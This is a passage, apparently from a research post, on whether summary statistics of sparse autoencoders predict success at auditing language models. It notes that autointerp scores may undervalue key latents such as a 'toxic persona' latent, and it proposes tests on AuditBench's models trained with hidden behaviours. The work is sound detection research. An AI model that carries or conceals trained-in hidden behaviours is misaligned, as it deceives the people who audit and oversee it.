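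The plain mean autointerp score comes closest to predicting success at the last step, because it gives rare latents the same weight as common ones. But a very useful latent might still score badly. Wang and colleagues found that many of their most important latents respond to the character of a long passage but fire on tokens with no obvious connection to it. A test in which a judge decides whether the right tokens are marked could therefore give the toxic persona latent a low score, and a developer who discarded low-scoring latents might lose the most important one.

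Researchers could use *AuditBench* to test these ideas. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of the hidden-behaviour models based on Qwen 3 14B, a smaller model, so training many SAEs on it would take less compute. Researchers could train SAEs that differ in width, L0 and design, and use each one to compare the altered models with the original. They could then measure how often each SAE's output contains strong evidence of the hidden behaviour, which the benchmark can already score without running the agent. Correlating those results with each summary statistic would show whether any of them predicts discovery, at least for behaviours that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.
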